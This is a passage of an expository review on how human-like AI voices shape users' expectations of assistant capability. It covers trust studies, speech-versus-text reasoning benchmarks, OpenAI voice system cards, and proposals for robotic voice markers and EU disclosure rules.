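The interviews can't show that the voices caused the high expectations, because every assistant had a voice and people were recalling what they had thought months earlier. Luger and Sellen report that users of Google Now, which had less of a personality, had more accurate expectations than users of Siri. But one of the few Google Now users told them "my expectations were always high", and the two products differed in far more than personality. The sample also included no one who had stopped using their assistant entirely, and those people's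 expectations may have fallen furthest.

### Language models and errors that users can't see

A fluent wrong answer from a language model is often harder to notice than a phone calling the wrong person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

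Jones and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that using an assistant doesn't by itself teach people how good it is. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept a reliable assistant's answers 67% of the time and an unreliable one's 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no clear advantage for the reliable assistant. Reliance was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

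Feedback also changed people's opinions more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, participants who had seen the assistant fail four times in a row rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7, so they no longer overestimated it by much, if at all. It still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, about which they had been unsure.

When errors are hard to see, people can even come to see an assistant as more capable as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Their ratings of its competence rose by an average of 0.14 points per session, or just over half a point from the first day to the last, whether or not it adapted to their personal information. Their ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed the same, so they don't seem to have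 thought the replies had improved.

Akbulut and colleagues did not check whether the advice was good, so the higher ratings may have been deserved. About one in ten participants dropped out, and they may have been less impressed. Still, relationship advice rarely proves clearly right or wrong within a week, so participants had few occasions to lower their opinion.

*Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with a language model, also found that trust rose during use. It increased by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mainly among people who started with little trust. This resembles the response to the "toddler", although people who start low also have more room to rise.

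Some users of language models do notice errors, but they react differently from the phone users of 2015. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found that plausible but false answers did not make people distrust a model altogether, but made them more careful where the stakes were high or where they knew the subject. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), based on observations and interviews, describes people weighing what a model lets them do against the consequences of a mistake, and often deciding that the gains were worth it. Luger and Sellen's users, in contrast, had abandoned tasks after a few failures. A modern model succeeds far more often, so its users have more reason to tolerate its failures.

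These findings suggest that a voice inflates perceived capability most at first contact, before people have other evidence, and that this effect lasts longest when they can't see errors. The role of visible errors is well supported for typed advice, but extending it to voices is an inference, because none of these studies compared people's expectations of two voices before and after they used an assistant with a known success rate.

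A simple calculation shows why experience can work in either direction. What users see of an assistant's record is:

apparent success rate = actual success rate + (share of errors missed × actual error rate)

Suppose the kitchen assistant described earlier succeeds on 5 of 10 requests, and that people expect 6 successes from its robotic voice and 8 from its human one. If they notice every error, both groups' expectations should eventually fall to 5. If they miss four out of five errors, the apparent success rate is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9, and both groups' expectations should rise to 9. Experience removes the difference between the voices in both cases, but in the second it leaves everyone overestimating the assistant's success rate by 40 percentage points.

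The calculation assumes that people miss the same share of errors with either voice. If they miss more when a human voice gives the answers, as the intelligence ratings of the Puzzle Master weakly suggest, the two groups will settle on different estimates of what the assistant can do, and the difference will outlast the first impression.

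## Current voice models: how human they sound and how well they reason

Most of the experiments so far used actors, scripts or hidden operators instead of a working voice assistant. Researchers have now measured what real voice systems can do, sometimes by giving them the same tasks they give text systems.

### From a chain of programs to a single model

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the first version of ChatGPT's voice mode linked three models. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and text-to-speech software read the reply aloud. Engineers call this design a cascade. A cascade can use any language model, including the best one available. But each step adds delay, and a plain transcript leaves out tone of voice. If someone groans "great, another delay", the language model may receive only the words, without the tone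 that marks them as sarcastic.

In the second design, a single model takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI built GPT-4o this way, training one neural network on text, images and audio. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it answered speech after 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person does. A model like this can use a speaker's groan as well as the words. GPT-4o still had to wait for its turn, and it judged from silence whether the user had finished. OpenAI's engineers Uberti and Malkani say that a system cuts the user off if it guesses too soon and seems sluggish if it guesses too late.

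GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time (full duplex). Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It also has the main advantage of the cascade, because it can pass questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch). It keeps talking in the meantime and brings in the answer when it arrives.

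### Why a quick reply can be a worse one

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares written answers to drafting and real-time speech to a live performance. Suppose a traveller asks which of two routes reaches Utrecht first. A text model can work out both arrival times and correct a missed change of trains before it replies. If a voice model begins "The 10:02 gets you there first" a third of a second after the question, it has picked a route before working out the arrival times. If the answer is wrong, the model can correct it later, but the traveller will already have heard it.

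A voice model could also reason before it speaks. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that in many such systems, the written reasoning has to finish before speech can begin. When Lin and colleagues set GPT-5 to reason at high effort, it took 35.9 seconds to produce its first word of text. Many people would accept that wait on a screen, but on the phone they might think the call had dropped.

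### The VERA benchmark

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, VERA, to measure how much worse AI systems reason in voice than in text. They took 2,931 questions from five existing text benchmarks, reworded them for speech and turned them into audio. They then tested 12 voice systems and several text models. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 97.8% of a sample of 1,000.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems. LiveAnswer is a cascade the researchers built, in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a smaller model turned its output into a reply to be spoken.

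| Task | GPT-5, text (low effort) | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice | LiveAnswer, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| Tracking details in long documents | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Short factual questions | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
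| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 27.0 |

GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model at the time, scored 40.4 points below GPT-5 on average. But these are different models, and GPT-4o did badly even in text. Its score divides the gap into two parts:

GPT-5 text − GPT-realtime = (GPT-5 text − GPT-4o text) + (GPT-4o text − GPT-realtime)

40.4 = 35.2 + 5.2

About 87% of the gap therefore lies between two text models. The remaining 5.2 points may not all be due to speech either, because GPT-4o could search the web and the results table lists no such access for GPT-realtime. Lin and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of speech. They deliberately compared voice products with the most accurate text models, so VERA is a good guide to what someone loses by switching from typing to talking, but it doesn't test well whether speaking itself harms reasoning.

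LiveAnswer comes closer to such a test, since GPT-5 did its reasoning. LiveAnswer scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 in mathematics, largely because the narrating model introduced inconsistencies when putting the reasoning into words. It failed almost completely on long documents, where many answers had to match an exact string of text. Excluding that task, LiveAnswer averaged 33.7%, compared with 44.4% for GPT-5. It took 10.5 seconds to start speaking.

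Lin and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that extra thinking time doesn't help voice models. With its thinking mode on, an open model called Audio Flamingo 3 took 15.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.4, and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. Because it got almost everything wrong either way, we can learn little from it about what a strong model could do with the same time.

### Newer comparisons of speech and text

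*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) reported a similar gap on practical work. Simulated customers phoned AI agents with 278 requests, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, changing a flight or disputing a bill. An agent succeeded only if the company's database ended up in the right state and the customer got the right information. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% on a clear line, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

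Much of the difference between voice agents and text models again comes from whether the model reasons at length. Ray and colleagues write that on a clear line, the voice agents had nearly caught up with text models that don't reason before answering. Noise and accents lowered the voice agents' performance further. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clear-line performance when callers had diverse accents, while Google's was almost unaffected.

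Faster voice agents sometimes complete more tasks than slower ones. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested how well voice agents use software tools when people hesitate or correct themselves. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks and Google's Gemini Live 3.1 completed 54%. The slowest system, a cascade with a delay of 10.12 seconds, completed 45%. Gemini was the fastest at 4.25 seconds, but it didn't reply in 22 scenarios.

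Giving one model the same task in text and in speech is a better way to isolate the effect of spoken input on accuracy. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) did this in Persian with Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The model answered 59.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly in text and 40.2% in speech, but its scores were much closer in reading comprehension based on Wikipedia (97.8% and 92.2%). *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four open models were all less accurate with spoken questions. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, using a separate speech recogniser recovered 7.5 of the 12.8 points it had lost on a set of hard reasoning problems, but lowered its accuracy on another set of questions.

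Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone on questions that depended partly on how something sounded. Some of that difference came from how it formatted its answers.

The latest models lose much less accuracy when they work from speech instead of text. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) had models pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did about as well from audio as from an accurate transcript, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.555 from audio and 0.589 from a transcript, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Talk2Agent* (September 2026) tested a text agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with typed and spoken versions of 60 tasks. Rewriting the typed requests the way people talk lowered the score by about as much as the worst Gemini speech interface did, so conversational wording may affect performance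 as much as audio input does.

| Comparison | Text score | Speech score | Same model answers both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, average of five tasks | 51.7% | 11.3% | No |
| Ray and colleagues, customer service on a clear line | 85% | 31–51% | No |
| *PARSA-Bench*, Persian multiple choice | 59.4% | 40.2% | Yes |
| *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, GPT-4o | 0.589 | 0.555 | Yes |
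| *Talk2Agent*, Gemini speech interfaces | 40.8 | 37.3–43.2 | Yes |

The biggest gaps are between different models, which helps explain why ChatGPT's voice mode improved so much in July 2026. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the previous version ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, so someone who typed one question and spoke the next could move to a much older model without leaving the app.

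GPT-Live-1 narrowed that gap by passing hard questions to GPT-5.5. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting answered 84.2% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3% for the old voice mode. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online, it scored 75.2% at the same setting, compared with 0.7% for the old mode. These scores can't be compared with those on VERA, because Lin and colleagues selected and reworded the questions they took from both tests.

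These figures compare GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, so they don't show how much of GPT-5.5's ability remains in conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live-1 as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, but doesn't give the scores or specify whether GPT-Live-1 could delegate in those tests. Delegation also works only if the voice model recognises that a question is hard. Otherwise, the user gets the voice model's quick answer.

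In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on a benchmark of spoken customer service. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to paying ChatGPT users on October 15. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which should help with order numbers and email addresses.

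### Telling synthetic voices from human ones

Listeners often can't tell a current synthetic voice from a person's. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues in which people spotted synthetic speech about 73% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some generated by AI and some recorded by people, and did worse than chance at telling them apart. They often mistook the AI for a person and the people for AI. Many relied on hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, some of the same cues that Schroeder and Epley linked to the impression of a thinking mind. Speech software can now produce all of these. With so few excerpts, however, a few stilted human performances could have pulled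 average accuracy below 50%.

These studies look at whether listeners can be deceived about who is speaking, but people who open a voice assistant know they are talking to a machine. They may not expect it to reason like a person, even if they can't tell its voice from a human one. The results make some older experiments harder to apply, because those experiments used flat synthetic voices that no longer represent what speech software can do. Companies that give their assistants robotic voices today usually do so by choice.

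### Schmitt's argument about agency

Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that lifelike voices lead people to attribute too much agency to machines, seeing them as acting independently. In the LSE interview *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, Schmitt (2025) explains this effect as stimulus generalisation, the tendency to apply past experience to something new that resembles it. People respond to a human-sounding voice with habits they formed with other people, even when they know the voice belongs to a machine.

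Schmitt and colleagues based their paper on a review of earlier research and real-world uses, not a new experiment. Schmitt described signs that users "might attribute more capability" to voice systems than the systems have. The LSE article puts this more strongly, calling it a "stark" finding that the more natural a system's voice is, the more likely people are to overestimate it.

A review can show that many observations fit the idea that people overestimate voice assistants more when their voices sound more natural, but testing that idea requires experiments with several voices and a known success rate. Cowan and colleagues' listeners rated a computer as more competent when its voice was more human-like, but the computer was imaginary, so there was no success rate to compare with their ratings.

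Seeing agency in a machine is also different from thinking it capable, just as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot could seem more human but no more competent. Schmitt's explanation is plausible for cases in which people do infer ability from a voice, but it doesn't establish how often they do. Schmitt adds that the effect varies with people's hearing, culture and familiarity with technology.

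### Expecting too much and too little

The speech tests help show how far someone could overestimate a voice agent. A person who has seen GPT-5 handle 85% of customer-service tasks in text might expect the same from a voice agent on a noisy line. If the agent completes 38%, the best result in Ray and colleagues' realistic condition, that person has overestimated it by 47 percentage points. Their expectation would be a reasonable inference from experience, and they could have formed it even if the voice had no effect on them. But nobody has measured what callers to these agents expect.

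Listeners won't necessarily notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that voice models such as GPT-realtime tended to complete their answers even when those answers were wrong, and were less likely than average to stop without giving a final answer. People who get lost in a calculation usually slow down or trail off, so listeners may take smooth delivery as a sign that the answer is correct.

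Voice assistants that sound equally fluent can differ in how well they reason. Paying users of GPT-Live-1 can choose between Instant, Medium and High settings, while at launch free users had a smaller voice model that could call only on GPT-5.5 Instant. Someone who hears a friend's assistant solve a difficult problem on High may expect the free version to do the same.

There are early signs that people treat the new systems more like human listeners. Yelp, a review site, uses GPT-Live-1 to answer restaurants' phones. In OpenAI's September announcement, Yelp's chief technology officer says callers now speak in "fuller, more natural sentences", whereas Luger and Sellen's phone users cut their requests down to keywords. This is a testimonial from an OpenAI customer and includes no figures. The callers may also be right to speak this way, since the system probably understands full sentences better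 than Siri did in 2015.

People who judge a voice assistant by human ability can also expect too little of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI has 3 new AI voice models* describes GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates speech from more than 70 languages while keeping pace with the speaker. No human interpreter can do that, and few people could answer graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A user who thinks of the assistant as a bright friend may never ask it to do either.

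One user can make both mistakes, because machines' strengths don't go together the way people's do. Someone who knew graduate-level physics could almost certainly take down an email address over the phone, but speech systems are known to struggle with names, addresses and order numbers. Ray and colleagues told their agents to have callers spell these out letter by letter.

Averaging across tasks can hide how badly a user misjudges an assistant on each one. If a user expects 80% success at both taking down addresses and translating, and the assistant achieves 60% and 98%, the average expectation of 80% is close to the average result of 79%. Yet the user's estimate is 20 points too high for addresses and 18 points too low for translation.

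### What OpenAI has said about voice and trust

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI warned that a "human-like, high-fidelity voice" might make false statements more harmful and lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust", meaning trust that doesn't match how reliable a system is. For example, a user might trust a wrong answer because of the voice.

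OpenAI reported that some of its testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." That suggests attachment rather than an inflated view of the model's knowledge. OpenAI did not measure whether people believed more of what GPT-4o said when they heard it. Experiments with other systems, by Cohn and colleagues and by Gaiser and Utz, found that people believed answers slightly more when they were spoken.

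The same document shows why even a careful user might have misjudged the voice version. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 89.4% of one set of medical licensing questions given as text. The company said more work was needed to find out whether results like this carried over to speech. It had compared text and speech for safety, and the model avoided unsafe replies about equally often in text (95%) and in audio (93%).

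OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-Live includes a test based on the earlier concern about attachment. The test used recordings of real users, chosen because the old voice mode had handled them poorly. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for responding safely to emotional reliance and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference that could be due to chance. Testers also probed the model for impersonation, scams and manipulation. The card has no test for the warning about miscalibrated trust, because all of these tests measure what the model says or does rather than what users believe it can do.

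OpenAI has made the voice more human. In conversations of five to ten minutes, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old mode 75.7% of the time. It says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user is talking, which OpenAI says lets people know it is following along. Between people, "got it" usually means that the listener has understood. Someone who hears it after reading out a booking reference may not ask the assistant to repeat the reference back. OpenAI has not published how often the model has the reference right when it says "got it".

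## Proposals to make voice assistants sound and act like machines

If "got it" leads people to think an assistant understands more than it does, its maker could remove the phrase or make the whole assistant sound less like a person. Researchers have proposed matching an assistant's voice to its abilities, adding a robotic sound effect to every AI voice, and modelling assistants on objects instead of people. The European Union requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

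| Remedy | What changes | Closest evidence on perceived capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched voice | Voice, looks and wording suit the machine's abilities | A robotic face and voice did not reliably change competence ratings | One voice can't reflect uneven abilities |
| Audible marker | Every AI voice has the same robotic effect | The same experiment, which used a similar effect | Speech may be harder to follow |
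| Non-human metaphor | The assistant talks like an encyclopedia or a calculator | No difference in perceived intelligence | People enjoy it slightly less |
| Disclosure | People learn that they are talking to an AI | Voices still affected ratings when people knew | People don't learn how able the AI is |

### Lower expectations or more accurate ones

A remedy can lower people's expectations of every assistant or help them tell a good assistant from a bad one. Suppose one assistant succeeds on 5 of 10 requests and another on 9. As with the kitchen assistant, people expect 8 successes from a human voice and 6 from a robotic one.

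| Voices | Error for the weak assistant | Error for the strong assistant | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | +30 points | −10 points | 20 points |
| Both robotic | +10 points | −30 points | 20 points |
| Weak one robotic, strong one human | +10 points | −10 points | 10 points |

Giving both assistants a robotic voice removes most of people's overestimation of the weak assistant's ability, but they then underestimate the strong assistant's ability by 30 points. The average error falls only when the assistants have different voices that match their abilities.

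Giving every assistant a robotic voice could still be worthwhile where overestimating a system does more harm than underestimating it. A driver who overestimates what a car can do by itself may not take over in time, while someone who underestimates a translation tool misses a convenience. Neutral names and modest descriptions, such as calling a travel-planning assistant a "toddler", also don't help people tell good assistants from bad ones if companies use them for both.

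### Voices matched to ability

Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, argues in *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019) that human-like voices encourage people to overestimate how well a device can think and use language. Moore wants designers to choose a device's looks, voice and behaviour together and base them on its weakest ability. A small device's voice should suggest a short vocal tract, and its timbre should suit the material of the case. The device's sentences should be only as complex as its software can handle.

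Part of the argument for machine-like assistants concerns usability. Moore's *Is spoken language all-or-nothing?* (2016) describes a "habitability gap", in which a speech system becomes much harder to use as it gets more flexible. A caller who can only say "yes" or "no" knows the system's limits, but someone talking to Siri has to guess them.

Moore links this gap to the uncanny valley, the eerie feeling that an almost human robot can produce, and attributes both to conflicting cues. Suppose a voice seems nine times more likely to come from a person than from a machine, while the plastic case seems nine times more likely to belong to a machine. The two cues cancel out, and the listener can't decide whether the speaker is a person or a machine.

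This theory explains why a mismatched device might feel wrong, but a voice could raise expectations without seeming eerie. *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne et al., 2020) reports limited evidence that more human-like voices seem less eerie.

Moore suggests borrowing from fiction, and studied the voices of robots, aliens and cartoon characters with Wilson in 2017. Huang and Moore (2024) report in *Freedom comes at a cost?* that the study found productions often alter these voices to suit the story, and that the alterations go with particular kinds of character. Audiences may therefore recognise a robot by its sound, but the sound doesn't tell them what the robot can do. Fictional robots are often brilliant, so a robotic voice could raise expectations, as Westby and colleagues suspected it did in their puzzle teams.

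In *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, Huang and Moore (2022) propose that a robot's looks and voice should be "honest signals" of its abilities. Epley uses the same term for tone and pace in human speech. In biology, an honest signal is reliable because an animal can't fake it. But a company can give any voice to any machine, so users could rely on the signal only if most companies chose voices that matched their machines' abilities. Huang and Moore also left open how people would respond to a robot designed this way.

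They partly answered that question with a 2024 experiment in Sheffield, in which 52 people each had three conversations with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot had an adult's face and voice, a child's face and voice, or a robotic face with the adult voice altered to sound like a Dalek from the TV series *Doctor Who*. Depending on the conversation, it answered science questions, told jokes or ran a quiz. People rated it from 1 to 5 after a one-line greeting and again at the end.

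After the greeting, the robotic version seemed less warm (2.06) than the adult (2.60) or the child (3.37), but it did not seem less competent. Its competence score averaged 3.33 over the three tasks, compared with 3.16 for the adult version. The margin of error for this difference is about 0.4, so the robotic face and voice are unlikely to have lowered perceived competence by more than about a fifth of a point. The robot's job had a larger effect on perceived competence, which people rated at 3.42 after hearing "I am a science robot" and 2.88 after hearing that it was a joke robot (p = 0.01).

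By the end of the conversations, the face and voice made no reliable difference to how warm or competent the robot seemed. The experiment changed the face and voice together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. All three versions ran the same software for each task, so people could not use the voice to tell a capable robot from a poor one, which is the purpose of Moore's proposal.

Moore's rule is also hard to apply to current assistants because their abilities are uneven. If an assistant translates as fast as people speak but mishears email addresses, a voice that suits its weakest ability may discourage people from trying its best one. Reading each address back letter by letter would let users catch the errors, whatever the voice sounds like.

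### A robotic effect on every AI voice

Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier want all talking AIs to sound robotic, however able they are. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Voices Should Sound Robotic Again* (2025) announced their proposal that January, and Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* gives it in full. They would pass each voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks their voices in the 1960s. It multiplies the sound of a voice by a steady low tone. One simple way to blend the result with the original voice is:

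output = voice × [(1 − m) + m × cos(2πft)]

Here *f* is the frequency of the tone, *t* is time and *m* is the strength of the effect. Raghavan and Schneier suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%. At 30 hertz and 20%, the part of a voice at 200 hertz keeps 80% of its amplitude, and two new tones appear at 170 and 230 hertz, each with 10% of the original amplitude. Human vowels consist mainly of one pitch and its multiples, such as 200, 400 and 600 hertz. The new tones don't fit that series, which makes the voice sound metallic.

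The effect needs little computing power and works in real time. Raghavan and Schneier wanted a marker that listeners could recognise in any language, even in a one-second clip. They accept that scammers won't use it, but expect most AI voices to come from large companies that could use it.

Proposals to make voice assistants sound and act like machines are meant to let people know that they are talking to a machine, not how good it is. A weak assistant and a strong one would have the same marker of being a machine, so the marker could lower expectations of both but wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

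Raghavan and Schneier do not report testing their proposal on listeners. The closest evidence comes from Huang and Moore, whose Dalek-like robot seemed colder at first but no less competent.

They also say that the effect leaves speech as easy to understand as before, but some readers of Schneier's blog disagreed after playing the samples. One with imperfect hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand, and another said that listening through headphones "kind of hurts". Several thought the voices sounded like a bad connection rather than a robot. A few blog comments aren't enough to tell how common these reactions are. But if listeners mistake the effect for distortion, they could judge the AI less intelligent, as listeners judged speakers with poor sound in Walter-Terrill and colleagues' study.

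### Assistants modelled on objects

Designers usually base a voice assistant on a human role, such as a secretary or a teacher. Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024), in *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces*, tested assistants based on objects instead. They recruited 240 people in the United States who used voice assistants at least weekly and played each of them four scripted conversations between a user and an assistant called "Z".

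In two conversations, Z talked about exercise like a doctor or a health encyclopedia. In the other two, it discussed life insurance like a financial adviser or a calculator. The human versions were chattier, while the object versions were more direct and cited sources. Z used the same synthetic voice in all four. Half the participants were told beforehand what Z was modelled on.

| Rating (scale) | Human roles | Objects | p |
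|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 4.43 | 4.42 | 0.50 |
| Liking (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.23 | 0.003 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 5.58 | 0.019 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.35 | 5.27 | 0.002 |
| Intention to use (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 4.88 | 0.28 |

People found the human roles slightly more likeable, trustworthy and enjoyable, but no more intelligent. Judging from the published statistics, any overall difference in perceived intelligence was probably below a tenth of a point. The object versions had plenty of room to score lower, so the high scores don't explain the lack of difference. For the insurance conversations, the paper reports identical test results for liking and intelligence, so one set is probably a copying error. The average intelligence scores for those conversations were still very close, at 4.43 and 4.40.

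A general rating of intelligence may not show what people expect an object to do. People trust a calculator's arithmetic but don't expect it to notice a forgotten debt, so they could rate it as highly as an adviser while expecting different things from it. The script also had the calculator ask about debts and suggest a cheaper type of insurance, which no real calculator can do. A better test would be to ask people which tasks Z could do, then compare their answers with what a working version achieved.

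Some participants thought Z's voice had changed, although its sound settings had stayed the same. One described the calculator's voice as "more clinical and less friendly", and another found the doctor's "more pleasant and human-like" than the encyclopedia's. Conversational style can therefore affect how human a voice seems.

Telling people what Z was modelled on made little difference, except that they were slightly less inclined to adopt the object versions when they knew (p = 0.044). Desai and colleagues advise designers to be discreet about such metaphors. One marginal result is weak support for this advice, and people can't easily use a metaphor as a guide to Z's abilities if nobody tells them about it.

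A machine-like design doesn't always make people rely on an assistant less. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha in which investors were more likely to follow an automated adviser when it was less human-like. The result was the opposite for human advisers.

### Telling people that the voice is artificial

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The first paragraph, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, they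 left Article 50 largely untouched.

A separate duty requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including audio. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Software must be able to detect the mark, but the mark doesn't have to be audible, so the duty doesn't ensure that a voice sounds robotic, as a ring modulator would.

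The exception may cover many home assistants, since someone who says "Alexa" to a speaker usually knows that a machine is answering. Disclosure matters more on the phone, where a caller could mistake a restaurant's AI for an employee.

Knowing that a voice is artificial doesn't remove its effect. In Cowan and colleagues' study, all the listeners believed that a computer had generated the voice, but they still gave higher competence ratings when the synthetic voice was more human-like. In experiments by Cohn and colleagues and by Gaiser and Utz, people who knew a machine was speaking found answers slightly more believable when they were spoken, but neither tested whether a robotic voice would have had the same effect.

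Disclosure might still weaken the effect. To find out, researchers would need to vary the voice and the disclosure separately:

effect of disclosure = (human-like − robotic, when told) − (human-like − robotic, when not told)

Cowan and colleagues' competence ratings for the two synthetic voices differ by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale with disclosure, but the ratings don't include the gap without it. If that gap were 2 points, disclosure would remove nearly half of the voice's effect, and if it were 1.08, disclosure would remove none. Disclosure should mainly change ratings of the human-like voice, because people who hear an obviously robotic one already know it is a machine.

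Disclosure may also affect how much people reveal to a chatbot, as the experiment Dolan described suggests, but knowing that a voice belongs to an AI doesn't tell people how often it is right. A warning that the assistant gets one booking reference in ten wrong would be more useful for judging its accuracy. Showing people the correct answers could also help, as it did for Jones and colleagues' participants.

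### Benefits of a human-like voice

Some people may find a robotic voice hard to understand, which matters most for those who can't check a screen. In experiments described in cs4fn, a computer science magazine, understanding synthetic speech seemed to depend more on how the ear processes sound, while understanding natural speech seemed to depend more on how the brain does. Hearing loss that begins in the ear could therefore make synthetic voices particularly difficult. People also found Heyselaar, Hagoort and Segaert's flat-voiced avatar harder to understand, though its face differed too.

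Many people also seem to prefer human-like assistants, although those who preferred GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT's old voice mode may have done so partly because its answers were better. Huang (2024) accepts in *My Fair Robot* that human-like design may encourage people to engage with a robot at first, but adds that users are often disappointed once the novelty fades.

A human-like manner can also make an assistant easier to use because, as Knijnenburg and Willemsen argue, it gives people some idea of what to ask. If a robotic voice made people go back to keywords, they might miss some of what a current assistant can do. Other benefits come from speech of any kind, including a machine-like voice. For example, Moore (2019) points out in *Talking with Robots* that speech helps people whose hands and eyes are busy.

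Designers can also make a voice clearer without making it more human. The guidelines in cs4fn recommend pausing around important words, speaking more slowly and saying "the blue pill" instead of a complicated medical name. An assistant could follow all of these guidelines in an obviously artificial voice.
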